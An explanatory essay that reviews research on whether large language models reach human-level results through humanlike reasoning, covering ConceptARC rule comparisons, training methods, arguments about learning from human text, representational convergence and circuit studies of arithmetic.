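# Do Language Models Think Like People? Evidence on Whether Human-Level AI Reflects Human Cognition or Reaches It by Another Route

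## What the question asks and how it can be tested

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, using text written mostly by people, and then usually trained further to be useful. LLMs now match or exceed people at many intellectual tasks, and linguists, psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists disagree about how the models do it. Some hold that the models reproduce human thinking, which they absorbed from human writing. Others hold that the models reach the same answers by computations people do not use. Still others expect people and models to share methods because the tasks favour those methods.

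A correct answer does not show that a model reasoned as a person would. In each of ConceptARC's 480 puzzles, the solver sees a few coloured grids, each paired with a transformed version, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked AI models to state their rules as well as their answers, and compared both with data from human participants. On one puzzle, a person wrote, "Select the colour that is in the middle of the input." Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, produced the same correct grid, but its stated rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them from lowest to highest, and return the second. The models received the grids as digits, one for each colour. The digits were arbitrary labels, but Claude's rule depended on their order. OpenAI's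 o3 stated the same rule as the person on this puzzle.

In an invented row that reads 3, 5, 8, both rules return 5. Relabelling the middle colour as 9 changes the row to 3, 9, 8. The rule that takes the middle entry then returns 9, while the rule that sorts the row and takes the second entry returns 8. The shared answer to the original puzzle shows only that both rules fit it.

Across the whole set, o3 got 77% of the grids right working from digits, and people got 73% right. In a run where o3 could also write and execute code, about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% for people. The comparison is not quite fair because people saw pictures, and nobody has tested whether they would take the same shortcuts if they worked from digits. About 19% of the human rules were also too unclear to classify, and all the rules are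 self-reports. Beger and colleagues found that the grid followed from the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they checked, which makes the rules reasonable evidence about the process but doesn't show that the rule came before the grid.

### How a language model is made

Training begins with a network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, have random values (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Developers break text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). During pretraining, the first stage, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about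 0.7, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

The amount of training data is public for some models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of an open model pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion text tokens for Claude Opus 5, from sources that include web pages, software code and physical texts. It also lists synthetic text written by other AI models, so some of what a new model learns from people reaches it through those models.

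The resulting base model can continue a document but is poor at following instructions. Developers next train it to imitate examples of good answers. Then people compare answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the LLM to give answers that this network scores highly. This last step usually penalizes the LLM for moving far from the earlier model, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), so the LLM tends to keep what it learned from human text.

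Reinforcement learning can also work without human judges. The model attempts a mathematics problem many times without a worked solution to copy, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers use this method heavily for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

An ability that appears during reinforcement learning may come from earlier training rather than being the model's own discovery. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, argues that reinforcement learning shapes what a model can already do, because it cannot reinforce an attempt that the model never makes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a training recipe that produced strong gains in Qwen, a Chinese model family, but failed on Meta's Llama. The guide attributes the difference to habits of self-correction that Qwen already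 had from earlier training on text dense with reasoning. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning starts from a model's existing behavior, but weaker evidence about what it can eventually produce, since an attempt that is rare early on can become common, and the model can then reach variations on it. Ettinger and colleagues released a version of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, so that researchers can check new abilities against a fully public record of the earlier text.

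### Activations, circuits and interventions

Inside the network, each token becomes a long list of numbers. A series of layers revises the list, and each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the numbers for "bat" may at first contain some information about both the animal and the sport, then lose the information about the animal if "baseball" appeared earlier in the text. The numbers the network computes while processing an input are called its activations. Activations change with every input, while parameters stay fixed when someone uses the model.

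Mechanistic interpretability studies which of these internal computations produce a model's outputs. One of its aims is to find circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Keller and Eisenmann give an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an earlier Anthropic model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then used it to reach Austin.

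A traced circuit is a hypothesis about how a model produces its answer. Researchers test it with an intervention, in which they change or delete an activation and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. For example, if a model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying Texas, replacing the Texas activation with one for California should change the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". If the answer stays the same, the model represented Texas but did not use it to produce the answer.

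### Origin and likeness

People often combine two questions when they ask whether a model thinks like a person. The first is whether the model's ability came from human text or from its own trial and error. The second is how closely the steps that produce the model's answer match the steps that produce a person's. Answering one question doesn't answer the other, because abilities from each source include some that rely on humanlike steps and some that don't.

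| | Steps resemble a person's | Steps differ from a person's |
|---|---|---|
| **Ability learned from human text** | An LLM names the capital of the state containing Dallas by way of Texas | An LLM adds two numbers along parallel paths, one for the rough total and one for the last digit |
| **Ability learned by trial and error** | AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned chess by playing itself, arrives at openings people already used | AlphaZero arrives at chess ideas that human experts did not have |

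The table includes AlphaZero, which is not an LLM, because the origin of its abilities fits unusually clearly in one row, while an LLM's abilities usually mix the two. The left-hand column is also provisional, because going through Texas looks like what a person does, but nobody traced a person's circuit to compare.

On the reflection view, a model reproduces human thought because its intelligence comes from human thought. On the independent-route view, the model reaches human-level results by computations people do not use. This view concerns only likeness, not origin, so it can be true of an ability learned entirely from human text. On the convergence view, people and models share methods, as they do on the reflection view, but the reason is that the world or the task would lead any capable learner to those methods.

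The reflection and convergence views therefore both fit the top left cell, so finding more likeness there cannot distinguish them. They differ on whether the likeness would remain if the model had not been trained on human text. The same view need not be right for every task. A model might recall geography the way people do but add numbers by a method no person uses.

### The level at which likeness is in dispute

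The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that any information-processing system can be described at three levels. The computational level states what problem the system solves, the algorithmic level states the steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level states what physically carries them out. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply these levels to LLMs and illustrate them with birds. All birds face the same aerodynamic problem in flying, but species solve it with different patterns of flapping and soaring. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) illustrates the implementation level with sorting, which can be done by Python code on a laptop or by a person with index cards.

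The dispute is about the algorithmic level. Everyone agrees that the hardware differs. Artificial neurons descend from a 1943 model by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts that treated each nerve cell as an on-off switch, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) contrasts such networks with the great diversity of cells in a real brain. At the top level, a person and a model given the same puzzle have the same problem to solve, though different histories prepared them for it.

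The algorithm that matters here is the set of steps encoded in an LLM's parameters during training. Engineers did not choose those steps, and the model's published software, a series of matrix multiplications, does not specify them. The same software can run a model with random parameters, which can do nothing useful.

Two systems can be alike at a high level of description and still differ at lower levels, because different mechanisms can carry out the same function. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. The computational linguist Philip Resnik uses the idea to argue against treating LLMs as models of the mind. His example is that sharks and dolphins both find prey, but sharks do it by sensing electric fields and dolphins by echolocation. He also imagines aliens who learn to write by reading everything humans have written, and asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like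 ours.

In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply to Resnik. The two sides disagree partly about the contravariance principle, which holds that the harder a task is, the fewer mechanisms can perform it, so systems that succeed at hard tasks should resemble each other. Resnik doubts that the principle applies to language because he thinks language breaks up into very distinct subproblems. Futrell and Mahowald respond that people process sound, grammar and meaning in a much more unified way than this implies. They concede that convergence may be possible without actually happening, and that researchers have to check whether it does.

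The level of detail in a comparison also matters. The shark and the dolphin do the same thing in a coarse description, since both detect a signal, locate its source and approach it, but no two brains match in a sufficiently detailed one. A claim that two systems are alike therefore has to specify the level of detail at which it holds. The useful level is one at which rival accounts predict different behaviour, as the two colour rules do.

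### What each kind of evidence can establish

A matching score establishes that two systems solve the same problem about equally often. Scores can overstate or understate how alike their reasoning is. When Beger and colleagues gave o3 pictures instead of digits, only 29% of its grids were correct, but 40% of its rules captured the intended idea, so the score understated its likeness to people. Stricter scoring helps somewhat. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best of the newer open models got 63% of single grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If errors fell at random, a solver with 63% accuracy would get all ten right about 1% of the time. The models therefore probably have a stable rule for some puzzles and lack one for many others.

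Matching errors are more informative than matching right answers, because many procedures lead to a right answer and fewer lead to the same wrong one. Ku and colleagues describe some errors by GPT-4, a model released in 2023, that differ from people's and others that resemble them. When GPT-4 counted letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. A person counting one by one would have no reason to show that difference. GPT-4's probability judgements, however, broke the laws of probability in a pattern much like people's. For any two events A and B, the chance of A plus the chance of B, minus the chance of both, minus the chance of at least one, must equal zero, but the totals from GPT-4's and people's estimates systematically differed from zero. Even matching errors are not conclusive,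 because a model that learned from the writing of people who misjudge probabilities could reproduce their misjudgements without going through their steps.

Tests of correlated activity compare a model's internal activity with human data. Researchers can use a model's activations to predict brain recordings, or check whether the model treats as similar the things people find similar. All such comparisons need an assumption about which quantity in the model corresponds to which measurement in people, which Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) call a linking hypothesis in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*. An apparent match under one assumption can disappear under another. Activity in two systems can also correlate because both respond to the same features of the input.

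A model may also fail to use information it contains. Keller and Eisenmann cite a study that read the truth of statements from the middle layers of a small Llama model with 94% accuracy, although such a model can still produce a false answer. The results from Mondorf and colleagues also need careful interpretation. Their models' activations grouped puzzles by operation, such as recolouring or removal, more than by the concepts that ConceptARC's designers had in mind. Nobody has made the same measurement in people, so this apparent difference from human thinking is unconfirmed. A human annotator picked the intended concept for almost 97% of the puzzles, but did so by choosing from a list of sixteen labels, which is a different task from solving them.

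Interventions show what a component does, and they are the strongest evidence available about a model's own steps. They cannot show on their own that a model works like a person. Researchers can delete almost any activation in an open model and watch what happens, but they have no equally precise method for people, and much of what psychology holds about human algorithms rests on behaviour. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that some of this behavioural evidence is now weaker. Psychologists once took certain patterns of behaviour as evidence that people manipulate symbols by rules, but neural networks with no such machinery built in now show similar behaviour. It does not follow that people work like LLMs. *LLMorphism* (2026) also warns against that step, since similar language does not entail similar processes in either direction.

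### Observations that would favour each view

In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro asks anyone who denies that a machine is intelligent to name in advance a test that someone could run and that would apply equally to humans. Claims about whether models think like people need a test that meets the same conditions, but they are not claims about intelligence. Gilestro defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals flexibly across many environments, and a model could be highly intelligent by this definition while working very differently from a human mind.

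The strongest evidence for the reflection view would be a similarity to people that doesn't help the model do the task. Suppose a model shares a human quirk of this kind, interventions show that human-like steps produce it, and a model trained on text without the quirk doesn't develop it. Copying would then be the best explanation. The view also predicts that models will rarely use human-like methods in areas where people left little written evidence of how they work.

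Learners trained without human examples provide the best test of convergence. If they still arrive at human methods, or if networks of very different design do so from different data, and the resemblance grows as they become more skilled, then human text is not needed to explain the resemblance. Learners trained without human examples should also lack useless human quirks, since nothing in the task would produce them.

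Strong evidence for the independent-route view would be a model that scores as well as people but uses different steps. An intervention should reveal a procedure that people do not use, and the model should fail where that procedure predicts failure. In the colour puzzle, renumbering the colours should lower the model's score but not people's, even when people work from the digits. If people working from the digits fail in the same places as the model, the difference came from the puzzle's format.

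## What learning from human text implies in theory

Pretraining rewards a network only for predicting text, most of which people wrote. Some have argued from this objective that models must think like the people who wrote it, and others that they almost certainly don't. Some of these arguments are about how capable models can be, and others are about whether models think like people. These are separate questions, because a model could surpass every person using humanlike steps, or fall short of people using steps that no person uses.

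### Predicting text by modelling the writer

According to the reflection view, the words in a document depend on what its writer was thinking, so a network that captured the thinking would predict the words better than one that captured only which words tend to follow which. Training should therefore push the network towards a model of human thought. The same argument implies that the network's ability should settle near that of the people who wrote the text, because training to predict them doesn't reward being wiser than they are.

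Suppose 60% of the writers who address a question answer it correctly and 40% repeat a misconception. A model that assigns the two answers those same probabilities has an average penalty of about 0.67, compared with about 0.98 for a model that puts 90% on the correct answer. Training therefore pushes the model to repeat the misconception four times in ten, even if the network contains the information needed to reject it.

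"Human level" here means the level of the best human writing on each subject, not the level of one person. A model that wrote about fish as well as an ichthyologist and about contracts as well as a lawyer would have a wider range than anyone alive without beating any expert in the expert's own field. People who expect a ceiling usually accept that a model could have this range, but they claim that prediction alone won't take it far past human level on any subject, and that rapid progress towards that level is a poor guide to what happens beyond it. Today's most capable models aren't counterexamples to this claim, because developers also trained them by reinforcement learning.

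The main objection is that a text depends on more than its writer's thoughts. A person can post a game between two chess engines, for example, but predicting the moves well takes an engine's skill at chess. News stories and measurements also depend on events that their writers didn't control. Training a model to predict human text can therefore reward abilities that no writer has.

Defenders can reply that a network of limited size won't learn everything that would help it. It performs a fixed amount of computation for each token. Working out an engine's next move may take far more than that, while guessing what a person would say about the game takes little. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the ceiling depend on how much a given network can learn about the world through people's reports, and that could change with every larger network.

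The argument for likeness also depends on the kind of text, being weakest for polished results and strongest for text that shows people's methods through errors or written working. If a document contains "17 × 23 =", any method that reaches 391 predicts the next tokens equally well, so a correct answer doesn't push the network to multiply as the writer did. But a pupil who writes that 47 + 38 is 75 has forgotten to carry the one. To predict that mistake with new numbers, a network needs to represent something about adding column by column.

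### Predicting can be harder than writing

The best-known reply to the ceiling argument is *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI. It begins with text that is easy to produce but hard to predict. One example uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short scrambled string called a hash. Computing the hash is easy, but designers try to make it impractical to recover the text from it. A person can post a list of hashes, each followed by its original text, without doing anything difficult, but a model reading the list from left to right sees each hash first and would have to reverse the function to predict the text. Similarly, a person can multiply 89 by 97 and write "8633, 89, 97", but a model that has seen only 8633 has to factor it to predict the rest.

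Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write, though to a lesser degree. The results section of a scientific paper reports findings that the researchers may not have been able to guess before the experiment. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting their text requires anticipating which mistakes they will make. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays someone so well that she reproduces their errors without being equally prone to error herself.

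It follows that a model with human-level ability would still have room to improve at the prediction task. Even some readers who rejected the rest of the essay accepted this. Yudkowsky goes further, arguing that the models' training task is "different from and harder than the task of being a human", and that it would therefore be surprising if they ended up thinking as people do.

Several readers criticized that step in reviews of the essay. One called it invalid reasoning towards a correct conclusion. Another pointed out that for the conclusion that models think differently, it matters whether their task is different, not whether it is harder. The same reviewer noted that the task of being a human also rewards more than human intelligence, since a cleverer person would do better at most of what people attempt. According to this reviewer, Yudkowsky retreated in the comments to the weaker claim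 that being human is not enough to solve the prediction task.

The reviewers are right that a harder task doesn't necessarily require a different method. Dividing eight-digit numbers, for example, takes more work than dividing two-digit numbers but uses the same method. The hash example is also a poor guide to what a network learns. Training makes small changes to the parameters, and no small change brings a network partway to cracking a good hash function. Lists of hashes would therefore have little effect on the network's methods, however hard they are to predict.

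Two other points in the essay give better reasons to expect a difference. One is that a writer already knows who is writing, but a network given an anonymous paragraph has to infer the writer's knowledge and purpose from the words so far, while keeping several possibilities open. Yudkowsky guesses that this inference is much harder than producing the next word once the writer is known. He compares it with predicting how a flint handaxe will chip, which people do without behaving like flint. The comparison is imperfect, because a network can't fracture like flint but might be able to run the same computation as a person, if that way of predicting the person's next word takes the least computation. Even then, it would also have to infer who the writer is.

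The other reason is that people can spend hours or days on text that a network has to predict with a fixed number of layers per token. If the writer's steps don't fit into those layers, the network has to find a shortcut or predict badly. Reasoning models partly get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps. So the essay lends some support to the independent-route view, mostly because people and models work under different conditions and only slightly because the model's task is harder.

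### How a copy can beat its sources

A model can also exceed the people it copies without any new way of thinking. The simplest mechanism is a vote. Suppose five judges answer questions that have two possible answers, each judge is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
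- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The total is 0.837, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time, although no judge does better than 70%.

Errors that everyone shares don't cancel. If all five judges hold the same misconceptions, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as each judge alone. If they instead share a misconception on 20% of the questions and make independent errors on the rest, with each judge still right 70% of the time overall, the majority is right about 79% of the time. Adding more judges can bring that figure closer to 80% but not above it.

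A language model trained on the judges' answers can carry out this vote when a setting called temperature is low. At temperature 1, the software picks each token in proportion to the probability the model gives it. That amounts to consulting one judge at random, and it is right 70% of the time. Near temperature 0, the software always picks the likeliest token, which is the majority's answer. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Transcendence*. If each source is equally likely to have answered any given question, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 can't beat the best source, because its average score is the average of theirs. At a low temperature, it can beat the best source if the most popular answers are good enough.

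They tested the idea on chess, using human games from the website Lichess. They removed every game with a player rated above a certain limit, then trained small networks to predict the next character in the records of the remaining games. The records contained only the moves and results, with no board or rules. Whether the limit was 1000 or 1300, the models played at a rating of about 1500 when sampled at a temperature of 0.001. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 is expected to score about 95% of the points against one rated 1000.

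The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players make more similar moves, which leaves fewer independent errors to cancel. Consistent with this, moves in common positions varied less in the data with higher rating limits. Most of the benefit of a low temperature also came from a small share of positions, as expected if the vote mainly removes occasional blunders.

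This undermines the simple ceiling argument, but it is little evidence of a different kind of thinking, because the model reached 1500-level play by choosing the moves that weaker players made most often. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

Voting is only one way a model that imitates humans can outperform them. Cunningham (2023) lists five in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*. A model can average out noise, answer each question like the specialists who usually write about it, and combine what different people know. It can also start from different assumptions and so find patterns people missed, or draw on knowledge that people use but can't put into words.

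Learning from specialists can avoid some of the shared errors that a vote can't correct. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world. In one set-up, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but a model trained on text from enough of them answered almost every question correctly, as long as they wrote mainly about what they knew. People don't always do that, and a model that learned from those who talk most about a conspiracy theory would learn from some of the least reliable sources on it.

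A language model can go further by combining knowledge from its sources, because it can then answer a question that none of them could. In a simple case of Cunningham's formal model, a quantity depends on three switches, each of which adds its own fixed amount when on and subtracts the same amount when off. Anna and Ben both know that the total is 8 when all three are on. Anna has also seen that turning off only the second switch brings it down to 4, and Ben has seen that turning off only the third brings it down to 6. Neither can work out the total when the second and third are both off. Someone who reads both their notes can, because turning off the second switch lowers the total by 4 and turning off the third lowers it by 2, which leaves 2.

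In Cunningham's equations the model makes this inference automatically. Real networks are less reliable, and can fail to combine two facts even when they can produce each one separately. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that needed two facts known to different experts, such as where a film's director was born when one expert knew the director and another the birthplace. Their model could recite nearly all the single facts but answered only 34% of the combined questions correctly. A shortcut based on which names tend to appear together got 20%. Accuracy rose above 60% when the model wrote down the linking fact first, which splits the question into two parts that individual experts could answer. Abreu and colleagues also note that their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills.

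Cunningham's fifth route works because people are better at recognizing good work than at producing it. A model can learn their judgements and then search for the output that scores highest. He cites an experiment in which people preferred a model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, though he doubts that the human writers had quite the same objective as the model. Training on people's comparisons of answers uses this route. It gives the model human standards, but the search for answers that meet them need not resemble how a person writes.

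An objection that is harder to answer is that a model that predicts human words, when asked what a superior mind would say, should give what people think such a mind would say. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, answered a version of this objection in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that predicting the next word well requires understanding the reality behind it, including the thoughts and traits that make people act as they do. He concluded that a good enough network could extrapolate from ordinary people to a person with far greater insight, to a fair degree though not indefinitely.

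But pretraining never tests this extrapolation. If no such person has ever written anything, a network that would give a wise answer and one that would give the popular idea of a wise answer could have the same penalty on every document. Which one training produces depends on what is easier for the network to learn, and Sutskever's argument doesn't show what that is.

Cunningham answers the objection more directly with a hypothetical example. Suppose that records of the planets contain a regularity that no astronomer has noticed, and that a language model trained on them has picked it up. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, the model would tend to give the answer an astronomer would give. But if it had to complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it would predict what was observed, and would do so more accurately than any astronomer. Human text contains observations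 as well as opinions, and observations can be more accurate than the theories of the people who recorded them. In 2023 Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model beating people in this way.

### Converging on the same picture of the world

The convergence view depends less than the previous arguments on the text having been written by humans. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are coming to represent the world in similar ways. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. A photograph of a running dog and the sentence "a dog is running" can both come from the same event, so networks that learn enough from either images or text should end up with similar models of what produced them.

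They give three reasons to expect this. First, fewer representations work for a network trained on many tasks. This is the contravariance principle, on which Resnik disagrees with Futrell and Mahowald. Second, the representations a larger network can reach are more likely to include the best one. Third, networks tend to settle on simple solutions, which keeps large ones from ending up with different, complicated representations that would fit the same data.

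Huh and colleagues also prove convergence in an idealized world, for networks that learn to tell which observations occur close together. Such a network ends up measuring the similarity of two things, *a* and *b*, by their pointwise mutual information, up to a constant:

log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*)) ]

If *a* and *b* each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.5%, they occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance, and the value is about 3.9. In the idealized world, every event has exactly one image and one description, so these frequencies are the same in pictures and text, and both networks learn the same similarities. Real images and sentences don't correspond one to one. The paper acknowledges that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that words may never capture what it is like to watch a total eclipse.

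To look for convergence in real networks, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they used a vision model's activations to find the ten most similar images, and a language model's activations to find the ten captions most similar to its caption. The score is the share of the ten that appear in both lists. Identical lists would score 1, and unrelated ones about 0.01. Language models that predicted text better also matched vision models better, but the highest score was only about 0.16, or between one and two matches out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, the more capable ones resembled each other more.

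Later work has mostly examined whether such scores reflect real similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that size alone can inflate them in two ways. Networks with more activations per layer look more alike by chance on some measures. Networks with more layers also offer more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the score because researchers usually report the best-matching pair. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their images, recalculated the scores and used the results as a baseline for chance.

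Centered kernel alignment compares all the similarities in a set at once. After the correction, its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the shared-neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart they are.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the shared neighbours show much. In a set of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be a loosely related picture because the set has nothing closer. When they expanded the set to 15 million and kept the number of neighbours at ten, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs trained on the same kind of data continued to agree. In a large set, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for the vision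 model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model. Image and text models seem to agree on broad categories but organize the details differently. The scores had also risen as language models improved, but this rise levelled off among recent ones.

Part of that collapse occurs because the test gets stricter as the set grows. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 cover about 1% of the set, but ten out of 15 million cover less than one in a million. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours with the size of the set, agreement stayed stable. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *From Plato to Aristotle* and also question the correction for chance. Applying the correction to the best-matching pair of layers can subtract more from larger models and erase a real trend. In one family of models, it changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared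 fixed layers instead and prepared the data as the original study did, the trend kept its direction. They conclude that convergence on overall structure is still an open question.

Researchers therefore still disagree about how to summarize the evidence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the case for convergence overwhelming but sees no consensus on what the networks converge to. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates agreement about relations from agreement about distances, and notes that the disputed measures differ in what they compare and at what scale. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that matching patterns may be spurious correlations, and argues that calling them representations of the world requires knowing how the network uses them in its tasks. The safest reading is that capable networks share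 broad categories far more than chance would predict, but that the evidence for finer agreement between image and text models is weak.

Even strong agreement wouldn't show that the convergence view explains why models resemble people. People took most of the photographs and wrote the captions, so vision and language models both learn from human choices about what deserves attention, as well as from the same world. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that imitate human reasoning, which could produce humanlike representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Networks with similar representations may also compute differently. For example, two networks may both represent 7 as close to 8 but add the numbers in different ways.

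### What the arguments predict

The ceiling argument is only about prediction, so it should be tested on base models, before any reinforcement learning. If it holds, larger base models should match the spread of human answers more closely, including the wrong ones. On questions where most writers share a misconception, a larger model should repeat it more reliably, even at low temperature. If larger base models increasingly answered such questions correctly when asked in the ordinary way, something other than copying would have to explain it. The test for human-like thinking is whether models make the errors that a human procedure produces, such as forgetting to carry a digit, on numbers that never appeared in training.

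Yudkowsky's argument predicts that better models will keep improving on text whose next words depend more on the world than on the writer. A good test would have models and human specialists predict the results sections of papers published after the models' training ended. If the models did better, that would show only that prediction can exceed human ability. To test his point about inferring the writer, researchers could change the activations that represent the writer's expertise, if a model has them, while keeping the text the same. The model's prediction of the next word should then change. That result would give direct evidence about the steps the model takes to reach its predictions.

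If a model outperforms the people it learned from by, in effect, taking a majority vote among them, its advantage should disappear when they all make the same mistakes. Researchers could test this by training models on sets of text with equal average accuracy but different amounts of shared error, which would separate the effects of diversity and skill more cleanly than the chess ratings do. To test whether models combine knowledge, researchers could ask questions that require facts known to different writers and whose answers appear nowhere in the training text. Cunningham's two ways of asking about Venus suggest a third test, in which a model that has learned more than its sources should do better when completing a record of an observation than when answering as an expert would.

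Researchers could test convergence without the shared human source by training a vision model on images from automatic cameras that nobody aimed at anything in particular, without captions or labels. If the model still came to resemble language models as both improved, the world itself would explain the resemblance better than a shared human source would. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reason that if brains and models are approaching the same picture of reality, larger and more broadly trained models should also match brain activity better. Most of the studies they review on model size support this prediction, but in one that compared trained networks with untrained networks of the same dimensions, the benefit of size shrank or even reversed.

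## Circuit studies of arithmetic, recall and planning

Schools teach a step-by-step method for addition. To add 36 and 59, a pupil recalls that 6 and 9 make 15, writes the 5, carries the 1, and adds it to the 3 and the 5 to get 9. Researchers can therefore look for those steps inside a model, which is harder when nobody is sure how people do a task. They can also test the model on every sum within a range and predict which wrong answer an intervention should produce.

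### Numbers as points on circles

LLMs seem to represent a number partly as positions on circles. On a circle with a period of ten, each increase of one turns the position by 36°, so 5, 15 and 95 share a position. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. For 6 + 9, the angles are 216° and 324°, which add up to 540°. That is a full turn plus 180°, the position of 5, so this circle gives the last digit of 15 but not the tens digit.

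A single circle is also imprecise. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), which explains how a network can add as if on a clock face, notes that the right answer scores highest but its neighbours score highly too. The network compensates by adding on several circles with different periods at once. The table shows this for 36 + 59 with a simplified score, the cosine of the angle between a candidate answer and the right answer on each circle.

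| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 94 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

Odd and even numbers are on opposite sides of the circle with a period of 2, which is almost enough by itself to rule out 94. The numbers 85 and 105 are the hardest to rule out because they match 95 on every circle except the largest, so a network that adds this way should sometimes be wrong by exactly ten.

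Researchers call these periodic components Fourier features, after the mathematical technique of breaking a pattern into waves. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found them in GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model that they had trained further on sums. When the model added 15 and 93, some parts of the network favoured all numbers close to 108, while others favoured all even numbers or all numbers ending in 8. The model needed both kinds of component to add accurately.

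Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They described each number by its positions on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, plus a component that grows steadily with the number. They call this a generalized helix, because a circle stretched along a line is a helix. To test it, they gave GPT-J a sum and replaced the activation for the first number with one calculated from the helix formula for a different number. This raised the score of the new answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they inserted the model's real activation for that number, so the formula captures most of what the model uses. A control helix, fitted to the numbers in random order, had no such effect.

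Kantamneni and Tegmark also worked out roughly where each step happens in GPT-J. Early and middle layers copy the helices for both numbers to the last token, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. They suspect that the middle layers use identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate that calculation, so "adding angles" describes only those layers' inputs and outputs.

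### Two paths to 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. They first trained an easier-to-interpret substitute for parts of the network. Its components, which they call features, often respond to one recognizable thing, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced which features influenced which others in producing the answer, and tested the resulting circuits by intervening in the original model.

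The model computed the sum along parallel paths. On one path, features for the numbers' approximate sizes led to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then to one for a sum near 92. On another, features for the final digits led to a feature for adding 6 and 9, and then to one for a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The traced circuit had no step that carried a 1.

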